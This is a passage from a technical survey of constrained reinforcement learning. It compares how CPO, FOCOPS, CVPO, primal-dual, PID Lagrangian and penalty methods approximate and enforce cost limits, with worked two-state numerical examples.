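CPO replaces the penalties with a fixed trust region so that it can take larger steps. Achiam and colleagues gave up exact constraint satisfaction with this change, before they introduced any convex approximation in the weights.

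### One update in numbers

Suppose the two-state agent is at p = q = 0.4, where its cost is 0.16, and the cost limit is 0.25. Suppose also that it raises both probabilities equally, which keeps the arithmetic simple, and that the trust region (δ = 0.03) is wide enough that only the cost constraint limits the step.

If each probability rises by x, the surrogate cost is 0.16 + 0.8x. It reaches 0.25 at x = 0.1125, so an agent that solves the surrogate problem exactly moves to p = q = 0.5125. The true cost there is 0.5125² ≈ 0.2627. The surrogate underestimates the true cost by 0.1125² ≈ 0.0127 because the agent now reaches state 2 more often than it did when it collected its data.

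CPO also linearises the surrogate in the logits. At a probability of 0.4, each unit increase in a logit raises the probability by 0.24 to first order. The linear model therefore allows both logits to rise by 0.46875, which gives p = q ≈ 0.5158. At these probabilities, the surrogate cost is 0.2527 and the true cost is 0.2661.

| Update | p = q | Surrogate cost | True cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current policy | 0.4000 | 0.1600 | 0.1600 |
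| Largest safe step | 0.5000 | 0.2400 | 0.2500 |
| Surrogate solved exactly | 0.5125 | 0.2500 | 0.2627 |
| Linearised in the logits | 0.5158 | 0.2527 | 0.2661 |
| Linearised, then shortened until the surrogate cost is 0.25 | 0.5125 | 0.2500 | 0.2627 |

The linearised step exceeds the limit by 0.0161, and 0.0127 of that remains when the agent solves the surrogate exactly. Nearly four fifths of the violation therefore does not come from the convex approximation. A line search can remove the rest by shortening the step until the surrogate cost is within the limit. A first-order method that solves the same surrogate without linearising it also arrives at 0.5125, with the same violation of 0.0127.

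A real line search shortens the step by a fixed factor, which can hide the remaining error. With a factor of 0.8, a single reduction brings the agent to p = q ≈ 0.492 and a true cost of 0.242, which is within the limit. With a factor of 0.9, the true cost is 0.254, which exceeds it. Both steps pass the surrogate test, so the first is safe only by chance.

The trust region, by contrast, limits the error directly. With δ = 0.01, the first update stops at about p = q = 0.47 and a cost of 0.22. The second update goes only a little further to reach the surrogate limit, and the true cost ends at about 0.251. It exceeds the limit by about 0.001 instead of 0.013 because the agent collected new data between the two updates.

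### From the theorem to the code

The CPO theorem assumes exact advantages, exact expectations and an exact solution of the surrogate problem. Achiam and colleagues' implementation meets none of these assumptions, and a method that avoids convex approximations removes only some of the differences between the theorem and the implementation.

| Source of error | Does the line search detect it? | Does a first-order method on the same surrogate share it? |
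|---|---|---|
| Old policy's states used for the new policy | No | Yes |
| Taylor expansion in the weights | Yes | No |
| Approximate solution by conjugate gradients | Yes, if the step breaks a surrogate constraint | No |
| Finite number of sampled episodes | No | Yes |
| Errors in the estimated advantages | No | Yes |
| Discounted estimate of an undiscounted cost | No | Yes |

The theorem covers only the error from using the old policy's states. *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* acknowledges that both its own bounds and CPO's omit the error from estimating advantages and costs from sampled episodes.

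The line search cannot correct sampling error, because it evaluates the surrogate on the same samples used to compute the step. In one of Achiam and colleagues' tasks, a four-legged robot collects apples while avoiding bombs, with a cost of 1 per bomb hit and a limit of 0.2. Each update uses 100,000 steps, or about 200 full-length episodes. If bomb hits are independent and discounting is ignored, an average cost of 0.2 per episode has a standard error of about 0.03 over 200 episodes. The estimate of the current policy's cost is therefore typically off by around 16% of the limit, before adding any error in predicting the next policy's cost.

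CPO uses neural networks to help estimate advantages, with a setting λ between 0 and 1 that trades noise against bias. For the more complex robots, Achiam and colleagues had to set λ below 1 for the cost. Otherwise the agent greatly overestimated the cost gradient and took unsafe steps, plausibly because the overestimate made too small a step seem enough to correct a violation. Linearisation did not contribute to this failure, because an agent that optimised the non-convex surrogate with the same estimates would also have misjudged the cost.

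CPO's surrogate estimates a discounted cost over an endless episode, whereas most safety benchmarks limit the undiscounted sum of costs over an episode of fixed length. Dai, Yang and colleagues (2024) point out this mismatch in *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Finite-Horizon Gradient-based Estimation*. The mismatch can be large. For example, if a new policy added the same small cost to every step of a 1,000-step episode, a surrogate with γ = 0.99 would predict only a tenth of the increase in total cost.

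Dai and colleagues tested the surrogate on a simple task in which an agent moves along a line and incurs a cost that depends on its position. The total cost over 100 steps must stay below 8. They made policy updates of a small fixed length and compared the predicted change in cost with the actual change. The prediction error was larger than the change itself, so predicting no change would have been more accurate. Even an exact solution of the surrogate problem may violate a limit of this kind.

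### Is there no theory of the convex approximation?

*Constrained Update Projection Approach to Safe Policy Optimization*, which introduces CUP, claims that the implementations of CPO and its successors "still lack a theory" of the difference between the original functions and the convex approximations. Gu and colleagues make the same criticism in their review, and both texts refer to "many error sources and troubles".

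Long Yang is the first author of the CUP paper and the second author of the review, and Yaodong Yang is an author of both. The review therefore does not independently confirm the CUP paper's claim.

The criticism does identify an omission in the CPO paper. Achiam and colleagues prove their cost bound for the surrogate problem but do not bound the error from replacing that problem with its convex approximation.

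However, the smoothness inequality supplies one if the true cost J_C is L-smooth in the weights. Because the surrogate and the true cost have the same linear approximation at the current policy, this single inequality covers both the Taylor error and the error from using the old policy's states. If the step x satisfies the linearised constraint exactly, then

J_C(θ_k + x) ≤ d + (L/2)‖x‖².

This constraint guarantee applies to the convex update itself and doesn't depend on the bound that Achiam and colleagues derive from the distance between policies.

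In the two-state example, the inequality gives a close bound on the error. Along the linearised step, the curvature of the true cost in the logits is at most 0.0768 and the squared step length is about 0.439, so the error can be at most 0.0169. The actual error is 0.0161. Halving the step reduces the actual error to about 0.0042.

*Constrained Policy Optimization for Provably Fair Order Matching* (2026) connects this inequality to CPO's trust region. If every eigenvalue of the Fisher matrix H is at least μ > 0, then ½ xᵀHx ≤ δ implies ‖x‖² ≤ 2δ/μ. The error is then at most Lδ/μ, which shrinks in proportion to δ rather than √δ.

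Dai and colleagues prove a similar result for an update with a linear objective, a linear cost constraint and a limit on the squared step length. They show that the cost exceeds its limit by at most half the largest curvature along the step times that squared length. Three of them, Juntao Dai, Yaodong Yang and Gang Pan, had criticised the lack of a theory in the CUP paper in 2022, and by 2024 they had helped to provide one.

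Such bounds are hard to use, though. L is usually unknown for a neural network, and worst-case values such as the one Agarwal and colleagues use are too large to be useful. The Fisher matrix can also have a zero eigenvalue, which makes the bound Lδ/μ infinite. This can happen in a ReLU network, for example, because doubling a hidden unit's incoming weights and bias and halving its outgoing weights doesn't change the policy. Dai and colleagues concede that the curvature in their theorem is difficult to obtain, so their algorithm adjusts the permitted step length after comparing predicted and actual changes.

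Their experiments on the line task can also help us judge how much the linear approximation matters. They used the same linear formula to predict the cost after an update, but with two estimates of the gradient. One was computed by differentiating through the simulator's equations of motion, and the other used only sampled actions and the total cost of each trajectory. They repeated the test for six trajectory lengths and five step sizes.

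| Gradient used in the linear prediction | Mean error, as a multiple of the actual change in cost |
|---|---|
| Differentiated through the simulator | 0.0007 to 0.14 |
| Estimated from sampled trajectories | 0.32 to 277 |

The linear prediction was accurate to within 14% on average in every setting when given a good gradient, but with the sampled gradient it was usually useless for trajectories of ten steps or more. Estimation error therefore mattered far more than linearisation in this task. The result may not carry over fully to CPO, whose advantage estimates should be less noisy than raw trajectory totals. The task is also one-dimensional and smooth. Dai and colleagues found larger errors on a simulated running robot and attribute them to its less differentiable dynamics.

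Theory can bound the error of the convex approximation, but a useful bound is usually impossible to calculate for a neural network, so the criticism is right only as a claim about practice. CPO's line search makes such a bound less necessary for the surrogate constraint. The Taylor error can still reduce reward, because it may produce a worse update direction or force the line search to shorten the step.

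CUP takes gradient steps instead of using a Taylor expansion, but it also predicts the new policy's cost from states sampled under the old policy, so it still has the larger error in the two-state example.

### Building in a safety margin

Achiam and colleagues expected their approximations to cause violations and added a margin, which they call cost shaping. They replace the cost C with

C⁺(s,a,s′) = C(s,a,s′) + Δ(s,a,s′),  where Δ ≥ 0.

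The shaped cost return is never lower than the true cost return, so a policy that keeps the shaped cost within d also satisfies the original constraint. In the two-state example, a margin of 0.01 would be enough. If the agent keeps its surrogate cost below 0.24 instead of 0.25, it stops at p = q = 0.5, where the true cost is exactly 0.25.

In the experiments, the agent incurs a cost of 1 for each step in an unsafe state. The extra term Δ is the predicted probability that the agent will enter an unsafe state within the next 5 or 20 steps, depending on the task. This prediction comes from a small neural network, which the agent retrains after each update. Because the network signals risk before the agent reaches an unsafe state, it makes a rare cost easier to learn from.

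Achiam and colleagues compared the true cost of CPO with and without the margin. The margin generally improved adherence to the limit, "almost completely accounting for CPO's inherent approximation errors". Without it, CPO still came close to satisfying the constraint. The comparison does not separate the sources of error, so we cannot tell how much of the improvement came from offsetting error due to the Taylor expansion and how much from offsetting error due to sampling or the use of the old policy's states.

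The margin is also a heuristic. Its size depends on what the network predicts, and nobody has proved that it exceeds the error of the next update. Achiam and colleagues gave it a weight of 1 in most tasks but 0.01 in the four-legged robot's apple-collecting task. Their main learning curves show the shaped cost in every task except the one without shaping. Where those curves settle at the limit, the true cost is at or below it. Part of CPO's apparent precision therefore comes from controlling a stricter cost than the original problem's.

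## Can the update be solved exactly, without approximating it as convex?

CPO needs a convex approximation only because it optimises over the network's weights θ. Its surrogate problem is already convex in the action probabilities when the state distribution is fixed to that of the current policy π_k.

*First Order Constrained Optimization in Policy Space* (Zhang, Vuong and Ross, 2020) uses this fact to derive an algorithm, FOCOPS, in two steps. The first step finds the best new policy among all possible policies, whether or not a network can represent it. The second trains the network to imitate that policy.

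### The best update in closed form

With states drawn from π_k and actions from the new policy π, the problem is to

maximise E[ A(s,a) ]  subject to  E[ A_C(s,a) ] ≤ (1−γ)(d − J_C(π_k))  and  D(π, π_k) ≤ δ.

Put a multiplier ν on the cost constraint and a weight κ on the KL divergence. For fixed ν and κ, the problem splits into a separate problem for each state:

maximise  Σₐ π(a|s) [ A(s,a) − νA_C(s,a) − κ log( π(a|s)/π_k(a|s) ) ]  subject to  Σₐ π(a|s) = 1.

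The objective is concave in the probabilities, so a point where its derivative vanishes is the global maximum. With a multiplier ζ for the requirement that the probabilities sum to one, this condition is

A(s,a) − νA_C(s,a) − κ log( π(a|s)/π_k(a|s) ) − κ + ζ = 0.

Solving for π(a|s) gives the ideal policy

π*(a|s) = π_k(a|s) · exp( (A(s,a) − νA_C(s,a)) / κ ) / Z(s),

where Z(s) makes the probabilities sum to one. The new policy is the old one reweighted towards actions with high reward and low cost. A large κ keeps it close to π_k, and a large ν makes it more cautious. The right values of κ and ν minimise the dual function

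κδ + ν(1−γ)(d − J_C(π_k)) + κ E[ log Z(s) ]  over κ, ν ≥ 0.

The proof uses convexity to show that a stationary point in each state is a maximum and to establish strong duality. Strong duality lets Zhang and colleagues choose the policy for fixed multipliers first, then the multipliers, without changing the answer. To establish it, they also need Slater's condition, which holds when π_k is feasible. The KL divergence of π_k from itself is zero, which is strictly below δ, and the cost constraint doesn't have to hold strictly because it is linear. If π_k exceeds the cost limit, the theorem doesn't apply.

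We can compute π* for the two-state agent that earns a reward of 1 for each risky action. Its current policy is (p, q) = (0.5, 0.4), its cost limit is 0.25 and δ = 0.01. Compared with the safe action, the risky action adds 1.4 reward and 0.4 cost in state 1, and 1 of each in state 2. The formula therefore multiplies the odds of the risky action by exp((1.4 − 0.4ν)/κ) in state 1 and by exp((1 − ν)/κ) in state 2. Both constraints hold with equality at ν ≈ 0.505 and κ ≈ 3.58, which gives p ≈ 0.583 and q ≈ 0.434.

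CPO's convex approximation reached (0.582, 0.434) on the same problem, and the true cost is about 0.253 for both solutions. At this step size, the exact solution is almost no better than the approximation.

### From the ideal policy back to a network

The agent usually cannot run π* directly. Computing Z(s) may require a sum or an integral over a large action space, and the network may be unable to represent the result. FOCOPS therefore minimises the average KL divergence from the network's policy π_θ to π*, over states that π_k visited. Substituting the formula for π* gives

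KL(π_θ ‖ π*) = KL(π_θ ‖ π_k) − (1/κ) E[ A(s,a) − νA_C(s,a) ] + log Z(s)

in each state, with actions drawn from π_θ. The last term doesn't depend on θ, so the algorithm never has to compute it. Averaged over states and multiplied by −κ, the rest is the surrogate reward minus ν times the surrogate cost minus κ times the KL divergence, up to constants. In other words, imitating π* is the same as gradient ascent on a penalised version of CPO's surrogate problem, with no Taylor expansion in θ. This objective is non-convex in θ, so the gradient steps may end at a local optimum.

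The agent collects one batch with π_k and reuses it for many small steps. In the main experiments, a batch has 2,048 samples, split into minibatches of 64, and the agent goes through it up to ten times. The update weights each sampled action by its probability under π_θ divided by its probability under π_k, so that the batch can estimate averages under π_θ.

Two checks keep the new policy close to π_k:

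- A per-state filter drops a sampled state from the gradient once the KL divergence there exceeds δ.
- Early stopping breaks off the updates when the average KL divergence over the batch exceeds δ.

Neither check strictly enforces the trust region. The filter removes the whole gradient term for a state, including the part that would pull the policy back, and updates for other states can still move the policy further at that state because all states share the policy's weights. Early stopping tests the policy after a step, so the last step can end slightly outside the region.

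### What the code leaves out

The closed form is exact only when κ and ν solve the dual problem. Zhang and colleagues consider that solving it takes too much computation for large state or action spaces, because it involves Z(s), so their code uses other values for κ and ν.

| | Ideal update | FOCOPS code |
|---|---|---|
| KL weight κ | Solved afresh at each update | Fixed by a sweep: 1.5 for robots with a speed limit, 1.0 for robots that run in a circle |
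| Multiplier ν | Solved afresh at each update | One gradient step from its previous value, kept between 0 and a maximum |
| Cost that determines ν | Predicted cost of the new policy | Measured cost of the current policy |
| Trust region | Constraint on π* | Per-state filter and early stopping |
| Surrogate cost within d | Enforced by the choice of ν | Not checked |

Zhang and colleagues report that values of κ other than 1.5 reduced performance by 7.4% on average, so the exact choice seems to matter little for their scores. It matters more for the theory, because with arbitrary κ and ν, π* still exactly solves a constrained problem, but one with a different cost limit and trust region. With κ = 1.5 and ν = 0, the two-state agent's target would be about (0.72, 0.56), with a cost of 0.41 and a KL divergence of 0.084, more than eight times δ. Early stopping would halt the agent well before it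 reached that target, at a point that depends on the optimiser's path.

The multiplier's update involves a further approximation. The derivative of the dual function with respect to ν is

(1−γ)(d − J_C(π_k)) − E[ A_C(s,a) ],  with actions drawn from π*.

(The paper's main text prints the reward advantage here, but the appendix derivation gives the cost advantage.) The second term is the predicted change in cost. Zhang and colleagues set it to zero because π* is close to π_k, and the cost advantage averages to zero under π_k. This leaves an ordinary primal-dual rule, ν ← ν − α(d − J_C(π_k)), with step size α.

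But the dropped term can be as large as the remaining one. At the best multipliers, the derivative is zero whenever ν is positive, so the two terms are equal. In the example, the ideal update uses all the slack of 0.05 and requires ν ≈ 0.505, while the running rule lowers ν or leaves it at zero. The approximation improves as the agent approaches the limit, where both terms shrink.

As Zhang and colleagues say, FOCOPS eliminates two of CPO's sources of error, the Taylor expansion and the approximate inversion of the Fisher matrix. But it introduces others by fixing κ, using a running ν and imitating π* imperfectly.

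### Which policy the violation bound covers

The abstract of the FOCOPS paper claims an approximate upper bound on "worst-case constraint violation throughout training". Achiam and colleagues prove this bound for CPO. Zhang and colleagues state it for π*, provided that π_k is feasible, but not for the network that the agent runs next.

Imitation can break the cost constraint even if π* satisfies it. Suppose the two-state agent has a network with one weight, which shifts the logits of p and q by the same amount. π* requires shifts of 0.335 and 0.138, so the network can't match it exactly. The policy with the smallest average KL divergence to π* uses a shift of about 0.269 for both.

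| Policy | p | q | Surrogate cost | True cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal policy π* | 0.583 | 0.434 | 0.250 | 0.253 |
| Closest policy the network can represent | 0.567 | 0.466 | 0.260 | 0.264 |

The network's policy is inside the trust region, with a KL divergence of about 0.009, but its surrogate cost is over the limit. A shift of 0.22 would have kept the surrogate cost below 0.25. The fitting step did not find that shift because its loss measures only distance from π*, not cost. A real network is far more flexible, but it also shares weights between states, so the same conflict can arise.

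This gap would be easy to narrow. CPO's bound holds for any policy that satisfies the surrogate cost constraint and lies in the trust region, however the agent found it. FOCOPS already checks approximately whether the policy is in the trust region, and it has the samples to estimate the surrogate cost. With a test like CPO's line search, the bound would apply to the network itself, up to sampling error, even if the network didn't match π*.

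### Solving the convex step at every update

*Constrained Variational Policy Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Cen and colleagues, 2022) also separates a convex step from a fitting step, but solves the convex step numerically at each update. Its method, CVPO, is based on expectation-maximisation, which alternates between computing a target distribution and fitting a model to it.

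In the first step, the agent draws a batch of states from a replay buffer, which stores experience from earlier policies. It samples several actions in each state and estimates each action's Q-values, the expected reward and cost after taking it. It then finds the action distribution with the highest expected reward, subject to a cost limit and a KL limit δ. The solution has the same exponential form as in FOCOPS, with Q-values in place of advantages. This substitution doesn't affect the distribution, because the two differ only by a constant within each state, which normalisation cancels.

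The dual problem is convex and has only two unknowns, κ and ν, so a standard solver can find them for the batch. Liu and colleagues prove that the solution is unique unless the reward or cost Q-values are constant across actions, the two sets of Q-values are proportional, or no distribution in the trust region satisfies the limit. They require some feasible distribution strictly inside the trust region, but the current policy may exceed the limit.

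The update is convex only if the state distribution is held constant. Liu and colleagues write the averages over states that the new distribution would visit, which would bring back the products that make a CMDP non-convex. However, their derivation treats the state distribution as constant, and the code makes it constant by drawing states from the buffer. The constraint also differs from the original one because it averages future cost over visited states instead of starting states. For the two-state agent at (0.5, 0.4), this average is about 0.27, while J_C is 0.20. The constraint is therefore stricter than the original here, but it could be looser in a task whose costs come early.

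The second step uses supervised learning to train the network to maximise the likelihood of actions weighted by the target distribution, while keeping its KL divergence from the old network at or below δ′. This minimises the KL divergence between the target distribution and the network in the opposite direction from FOCOPS. In the one-weight example, it leads to almost the same policy, with the same constraint violation.

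Liu and colleagues do state a cost bound for the fitted network. If the current policy is feasible, the next one satisfies

J_C(π_{k+1}) ≤ d + ε_C/(1−γ) + √(2δ′) · γ · ε_C/(1−γ)²,

where ε_C is again the largest expected cost advantage of the new policy in any state. With γ = 0.99 and δ′ = 0.01, the permitted excess is about 1,500 ε_C, compared with 1,400 ε_C for CPO.

This bound does not depend on the convex step. The same expression follows because the old policy's cost is at most d and the surrogate cost can rise by at most ε_C/(1−γ). Any other update within δ′ would also satisfy the bound, even one chosen to increase the cost. The bound also requires a feasible starting policy at each update, so it does not apply to the update after a violation.

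For that case, Liu and colleagues give a recovery result: if π_k is feasible and δ′ is smaller than δ, the next convex step is guaranteed to have a feasible solution. The agent can choose π_k again, because it lies within δ′ of the new network and therefore inside the larger trust region. The result guarantees only a feasible target, which the network must still fit.

An ablation suggests that satisfying the constraint depends heavily on the second step, the fitting. When Liu and colleagues removed the KL limit from that step and left the convex step unchanged, the agent failed to satisfy the constraint in a task where a simulated car has to press buttons while avoiding moving obstacles.

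The CVPO paper describes FOCOPS as optimising a parametric policy, and groups it with methods that use Taylor expansions. This is inaccurate, since FOCOPS also derives its target policy without reference to a network. The more important difference between the two methods is that CVPO solves for both multipliers at every update, which takes more computation.

### Convexity of the whole problem

FOCOPS and CVPO both freeze the state distribution to make a single update convex. The linear program over occupancy measures describes the whole CMDP exactly, so it doesn't need to freeze the distribution. Paternain and colleagues use this linear program to prove that the CMDP has zero duality gap, meaning that the dual problem has the same optimal value as the constrained problem, even though the constrained problem is non-convex in the policy.

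Let P(d) be the highest reward return achievable under cost limit d. Averaging the occupancy measures of the best policies for two limits gives a policy whose reward and cost are the averages of theirs, so P is concave in d. Concavity and Slater's condition together imply strong duality. The theorem also assumes bounded rewards and costs.

Slater's condition requires a policy whose cost is strictly below the limit d. If costs are never negative and d = 0, no such policy exists, so the condition rules out zero-tolerance limits in many tasks.

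For the two-state agent, the best policy under a limit of 0.25 is (1, 0.25), with a reward return of 1.25. The multiplier problem is to find the ν that minimises the maximum of p + pq − ν(pq − 0.25). At ν = 1 the pq terms cancel, leaving p + 0.25, whose maximum is also 1.25, so the gap is zero. But because this expression doesn't depend on q, every policy with p = 1 maximises it, including (1, 1), whose cost of 1 exceeds the limit.

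The theorem therefore shows that two values are equal, but it does not ensure that a policy found with the best multiplier is safe. *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2021) concludes from zero duality gap that constrained reinforcement learning seems fundamentally no harder than unconstrained reinforcement learning, apart from finding the multipliers. In the example, however, one must still choose between a safe policy and a very unsafe one after finding the multiplier.

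A finite network weakens the result. Paternain and colleagues prove that if the network can match any policy to within ε in every state, the value of the multiplier problem falls short of the true optimum by at most

(B₀ + ‖ν_ε‖₁ B) · ε/(1−γ),

where B₀ bounds the reward per step, B bounds the cost per step, and ν_ε is the vector of best multipliers for a slightly stricter problem. If both bounds and the multiplier are 1, γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.01, the loss is at most 2, on a scale where returns can reach 100.

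Paternain and colleagues concede that common policy networks may not satisfy the assumption. For continuous actions, a network often outputs only the mean and perhaps the variance of a distribution. Suppose one policy passes an obstacle on the left and another passes it on the right. A policy whose occupancy measure is the average of theirs may need an action distribution with two peaks, which a single Gaussian cannot represent.

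A grid world with two bridges illustrates the effect. The agent has to avoid the unsafe bridge with 99% probability. Solving the policy problem exactly for each multiplier effectively eliminated the duality gap. When groups of neighbouring cells had to share one action distribution, the gap grew as the groups got larger, and with the largest groups the agent could not learn a successful policy.

Their convergence theorem for networks also makes the strong assumption that, for every multiplier, a learning algorithm comes within a fixed error of the global maximum of the penalised reward. Finding this maximum is a non-convex problem in θ, and they justify the assumption by noting that such algorithms perform well in practice. Even under this assumption, the theorem bounds the value of the multiplier problem, not the cost of any policy produced during training.

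### Hidden convexity

More recent work asks whether gradient methods can benefit from the convex description without computing it. A problem has hidden convexity if a change of variables would make it convex. Fatkhullin, He and colleagues (2025), in *Global Solutions to Non-Convex Functional Constrained Problems with Hidden Convexity*, study problems of the form

minimise H₁(c(x))  subject to  H₂(c(x)) ≤ 0,

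where H₁ and H₂ are convex and c is an invertible map that the algorithm doesn't need to know. They also require ‖c(x) − c(y)‖ ≥ μ‖x − y‖ for some μ > 0, so that distinct points remain clearly apart after the change of variables. A CMDP with finitely many states and actions is one of their examples: x is a table of action probabilities and c turns it into an occupancy measure.

Under these conditions, every KKT point at which c is differentiable is a global optimum. In general non-convex problems, by contrast, a KKT point can be a poor policy.

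The condition on μ depends on whether the agent visits every state. Suppose the two-state agent earns a reward only for taking both risks, so that J = pq. At (0, 0) the agent never reaches state 2, so changing q has no effect on the occupancy measure, and no positive μ exists. The gradient is zero there, although the maximum return is 1. If one episode in ten starts in state 2, the return becomes 0.9pq + 0.1q, and its gradient at (0, 0) points towards a higher q, so that point is no longer a false optimum.

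The objective and constraint must also share the same map c. Fatkhullin and colleagues prove that the problem is NP-hard in general if they use different maps. In an ordinary CMDP, reward and cost share one occupancy measure, but a task with a discounted reward and an undiscounted cost uses two, so their guarantee doesn't directly cover it.

Their first algorithm starts each iteration at the current point x_k and solves

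minimise F₁(x) + (r/2)‖x − x_k‖²  subject to  F₂(x) + (r/2)‖x − x_k‖² ≤ τ,

where F₁ is the negative reward return, F₂ is J_C − d, and τ is a small permitted violation. If r is large enough, the quadratic terms make this subproblem strongly convex. The algorithm therefore still solves convex problems, but it obtains them by adding curvature and not by replacing the returns with Taylor expansions. First-order methods can solve them using gradients and function values.

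Fatkhullin and colleagues prove that the last iterate comes within ε of the global optimum and exceeds the cost limit by at most τ. For smooth problems, the number of gradient and function evaluations grows roughly as 1/ε², or as 1/ε if Slater's condition holds. The original problem doesn't have to satisfy Slater's condition, because hidden convexity ensures that every subproblem with τ > 0 does.

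They also prove that if the starting policy exceeds the limit by at most τ, so does every later x_k. This is because the quadratic term is never negative, so any solution of the subproblem has F₂ ≤ τ. This step doesn't need hidden convexity, which instead ensures that the subproblem has strictly feasible solutions and that the sequence reaches a global optimum. To stay within the original limit d, an agent could aim for d − τ, provided that the stricter problem has a solution.

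This per-iterate guarantee covers only the final result of each subproblem. In one version, the inner solver steps along the cost gradient whenever its current point violates the subproblem's constraint, so some intermediate points can violate it. In reinforcement learning, measuring the cost and gradient at such a point usually means running that policy. A robot could therefore violate the limit between two policies that are guaranteed to satisfy it. The analysis also assumes exact gradients and costs, which sampled episodes don't provide.

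The steps can also be very short. For a table of action probabilities with two actions and γ = 0.99, the worst-case smoothness constant from Agarwal and colleagues is about four million. Fatkhullin and colleagues set r to twice the corresponding constant in their theorem. With a slack of 5 and no predicted change in cost, the table could then move a distance of only about 0.001 per iteration.

Other recent papers also address what training converges to. *Learning Deterministic Policies with Policy Gradients in Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (2025) claims last-iterate global convergence for C-PG, a primal-dual method that adds regularisation to the penalised objective. *Global Optimality for Constrained Exploration via Penalty Regularization* (2026) reviews methods for constrained problems that are convex in the occupancy measure and finds that each has at least one of three limitations: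 it doesn't scale beyond small discrete problems, it needs a form of Slater's condition, or its guarantee holds only on average over training.

ReLU networks also violate the hidden convexity condition with μ > 0, because their weights can be rescaled without changing the policy, so different weight vectors can have the same occupancy measure. Restricting the condition to a small neighbourhood, as Fatkhullin and colleagues suggest for some problems, doesn't help, because the rescaling can be arbitrarily small. They also propose a weaker condition based on a generalised inverse of c, which might accommodate such symmetries, but they illustrate it with a piecewise linear map, not a neural policy.

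## Do multipliers and penalties keep the constraint during training?

FOCOPS derives an ideal policy, but its code updates the multiplier ν with the same rule as plain primal-dual methods. Those methods take gradient steps directly on the network's weights, without deriving an ideal policy or using a convex approximation or Fisher matrix. Their weakness is that the multiplier responds to a violation only after it has happened. Several later methods try to fix this with feedback control, penalties or a switching rule.

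### Why the multiplier lags

A primal-dual method moves the constraint into the objective, which becomes J(θ) − ν(J_C(θ) − d). After measuring the cost of the current policy, it updates the multiplier and then the policy:

ν_k = max( 0, ν_{k−1} + α (J_C(θ_k) − d) )  and  θ_{k+1} = θ_k + η ( ∇J(θ_k) − ν_k ∇J_C(θ_k) ),

where α and η are step sizes.

Suppose the two-state agent always takes the first risk (p = 1) and learns only the probability q of taking the second. Its cost is q and its reward return is 1 + q. With a cost limit of 0.25, the best policy is q = 0.25 and the right multiplier is 1, because each extra unit of cost brings one extra unit of reward. Let α = 2 and η = 0.1. The agent adjusts q directly, so q changes by 0.1(1 − ν) at each update.

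| Update | Cost, plain rule | ν, plain rule | Cost, with proportional term | ν, with proportional term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.200 | 0.00 | 0.200 | 0.00 |
| 1 | 0.300 | 0.10 | 0.300 | 0.35 |
| 2 | 0.390 | 0.38 | 0.365 | 0.91 |
| 3 | 0.452 | 0.78 | 0.375 | 1.20 |
| 4 | 0.474 | 1.23 | 0.354 | 1.31 |
| 5 | 0.450 | 1.63 | 0.323 | 1.30 |
| 6 | 0.387 | 1.91 | 0.293 | 1.24 |
| 7 | 0.297 | 2.00 | 0.270 | 1.16 |
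| 8 | 0.197 | 1.89 | 0.254 | 1.09 |
| 9 | 0.107 | 1.61 | 0.245 | 1.03 |

Under the plain rule, the cost jumps above the limit at update 1, but the multiplier ν is only 0.10, so the reward gradient outweighs the cost gradient and the cost keeps rising. The multiplier passes 1 only at update 4, when the cost is already 0.474. It keeps growing as long as the cost is above the limit, which later pushes the cost far below the limit, to 0.026 at update 11. By update 14 the multiplier is back near zero, the next policy breaks the limit again, and the cycle continues without dying out.

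The average cost over policies 1 to 14 is 0.250, although seven of them exceed the limit. The multiplier updates in a primal-dual method make the average easy to guarantee. Summing the updates shows that the average excess over T updates is at most (ν_T − ν_0)/(αT). If the multiplier stays bounded, the average excess therefore shrinks at least as fast as 1/T, however much the individual policies oscillate.

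Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020) point out in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods* that convergence proofs for primal-dual methods have relied on updating the multiplier more slowly than the policy, so the agent may run many unsafe policies before the penalty takes full effect.

### Feedback control of the multiplier

Stooke and colleagues treat the multiplier as the output of a controller meant to hold the cost at the limit. The plain rule is then integral control, which responds to the sum of past errors. A badly tuned integral controller makes the cost and ν oscillate a quarter of a cycle apart. The table shows this pattern, with the cost peaking around the time ν passes 1 and ν peaking when the cost returns to the limit. Stooke and colleagues observed the same pattern in a simulated robot task, where the cost and the multiplier oscillated throughout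 training.

Their repair is PID control, which adds a proportional and a derivative term. With e_k = J_C(θ_k) − d, the multiplier becomes

ν_k = max( 0, K_I · (running sum of e) + K_P e_k + K_D (e_k − e_{k−1}) ).

The proportional term reacts immediately to the current violation and falls to zero when the violation ends. The derivative term reacts to a rising cost, possibly before the cost reaches the limit. In the example, a proportional term with K_P = 5 lowers the peak cost from 0.474 to 0.375, and the cost then settles close to the limit. But the first violation is as large as before, and eight policies in a row exceed the limit instead of seven, although their total excess is about half as large.

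Convexity matters here in an unexpected way. Stooke and colleagues start from a 1988 analysis by Platt and Barr, who described the weights under a primal-dual method as an oscillator. Its damping comes from the matrix

A = −∇²J + ν ∇²J_C,

which is the curvature of the penalised problem. If A is positive definite, the oscillations die out and the method converges to a solution that satisfies the constraint. This is a convexity condition, and a neural network gives no assurance that it holds. In the example A is zero, because reward and cost are both linear in q, so nothing damps the cycle. The proportional term adds a multiple of ∇J_C ∇J_Cᵀ to A. That matrix never has a negative eigenvalue, whatever the shape of the problem, so feedback can supply some of the damping that convexity would have supplied. It acts only along the cost gradient, however, and cannot cure negative curvature in other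 directions.

The convergence result describes where training ends in an idealised continuous-time process. Stooke and colleagues have the stricter aim of keeping every policy within the limit, but they prove no bound on violations during training and leave a rigorous analysis of the new terms to future work. The practical benefit of PID control is also uncertain. *Saute RL* (2022), which introduces a rival method, found no significant difference between PID control and a plain multiplier, even after considerable tuning.

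### Exact penalties

A penalty with a fixed weight has no multiplier to wait for. Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2022), in *Penalized Proximal Policy Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, propose a method called P3O that replaces the constrained update with

maximise  Ĵ(π) − σ · max( 0, Ĵ_C(π) − d ),

with one such penalty for each constraint. (They write κ for the penalty weight σ.) The penalty is zero while the predicted cost is within the limit and grows linearly beyond it. The agent recomputes the prediction at every gradient step on a batch, so the penalty can switch on before the agent has run an unsafe policy.

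A penalty is exact if the penalised problem has the same solutions as the constrained one. According to Zhang and colleagues, this holds when the penalty weight σ is at least as large as the largest optimal multiplier. A squared penalty generally needs an infinite weight to be exact, because its slope is zero at the constraint limit and a small violation adds almost nothing to the objective.

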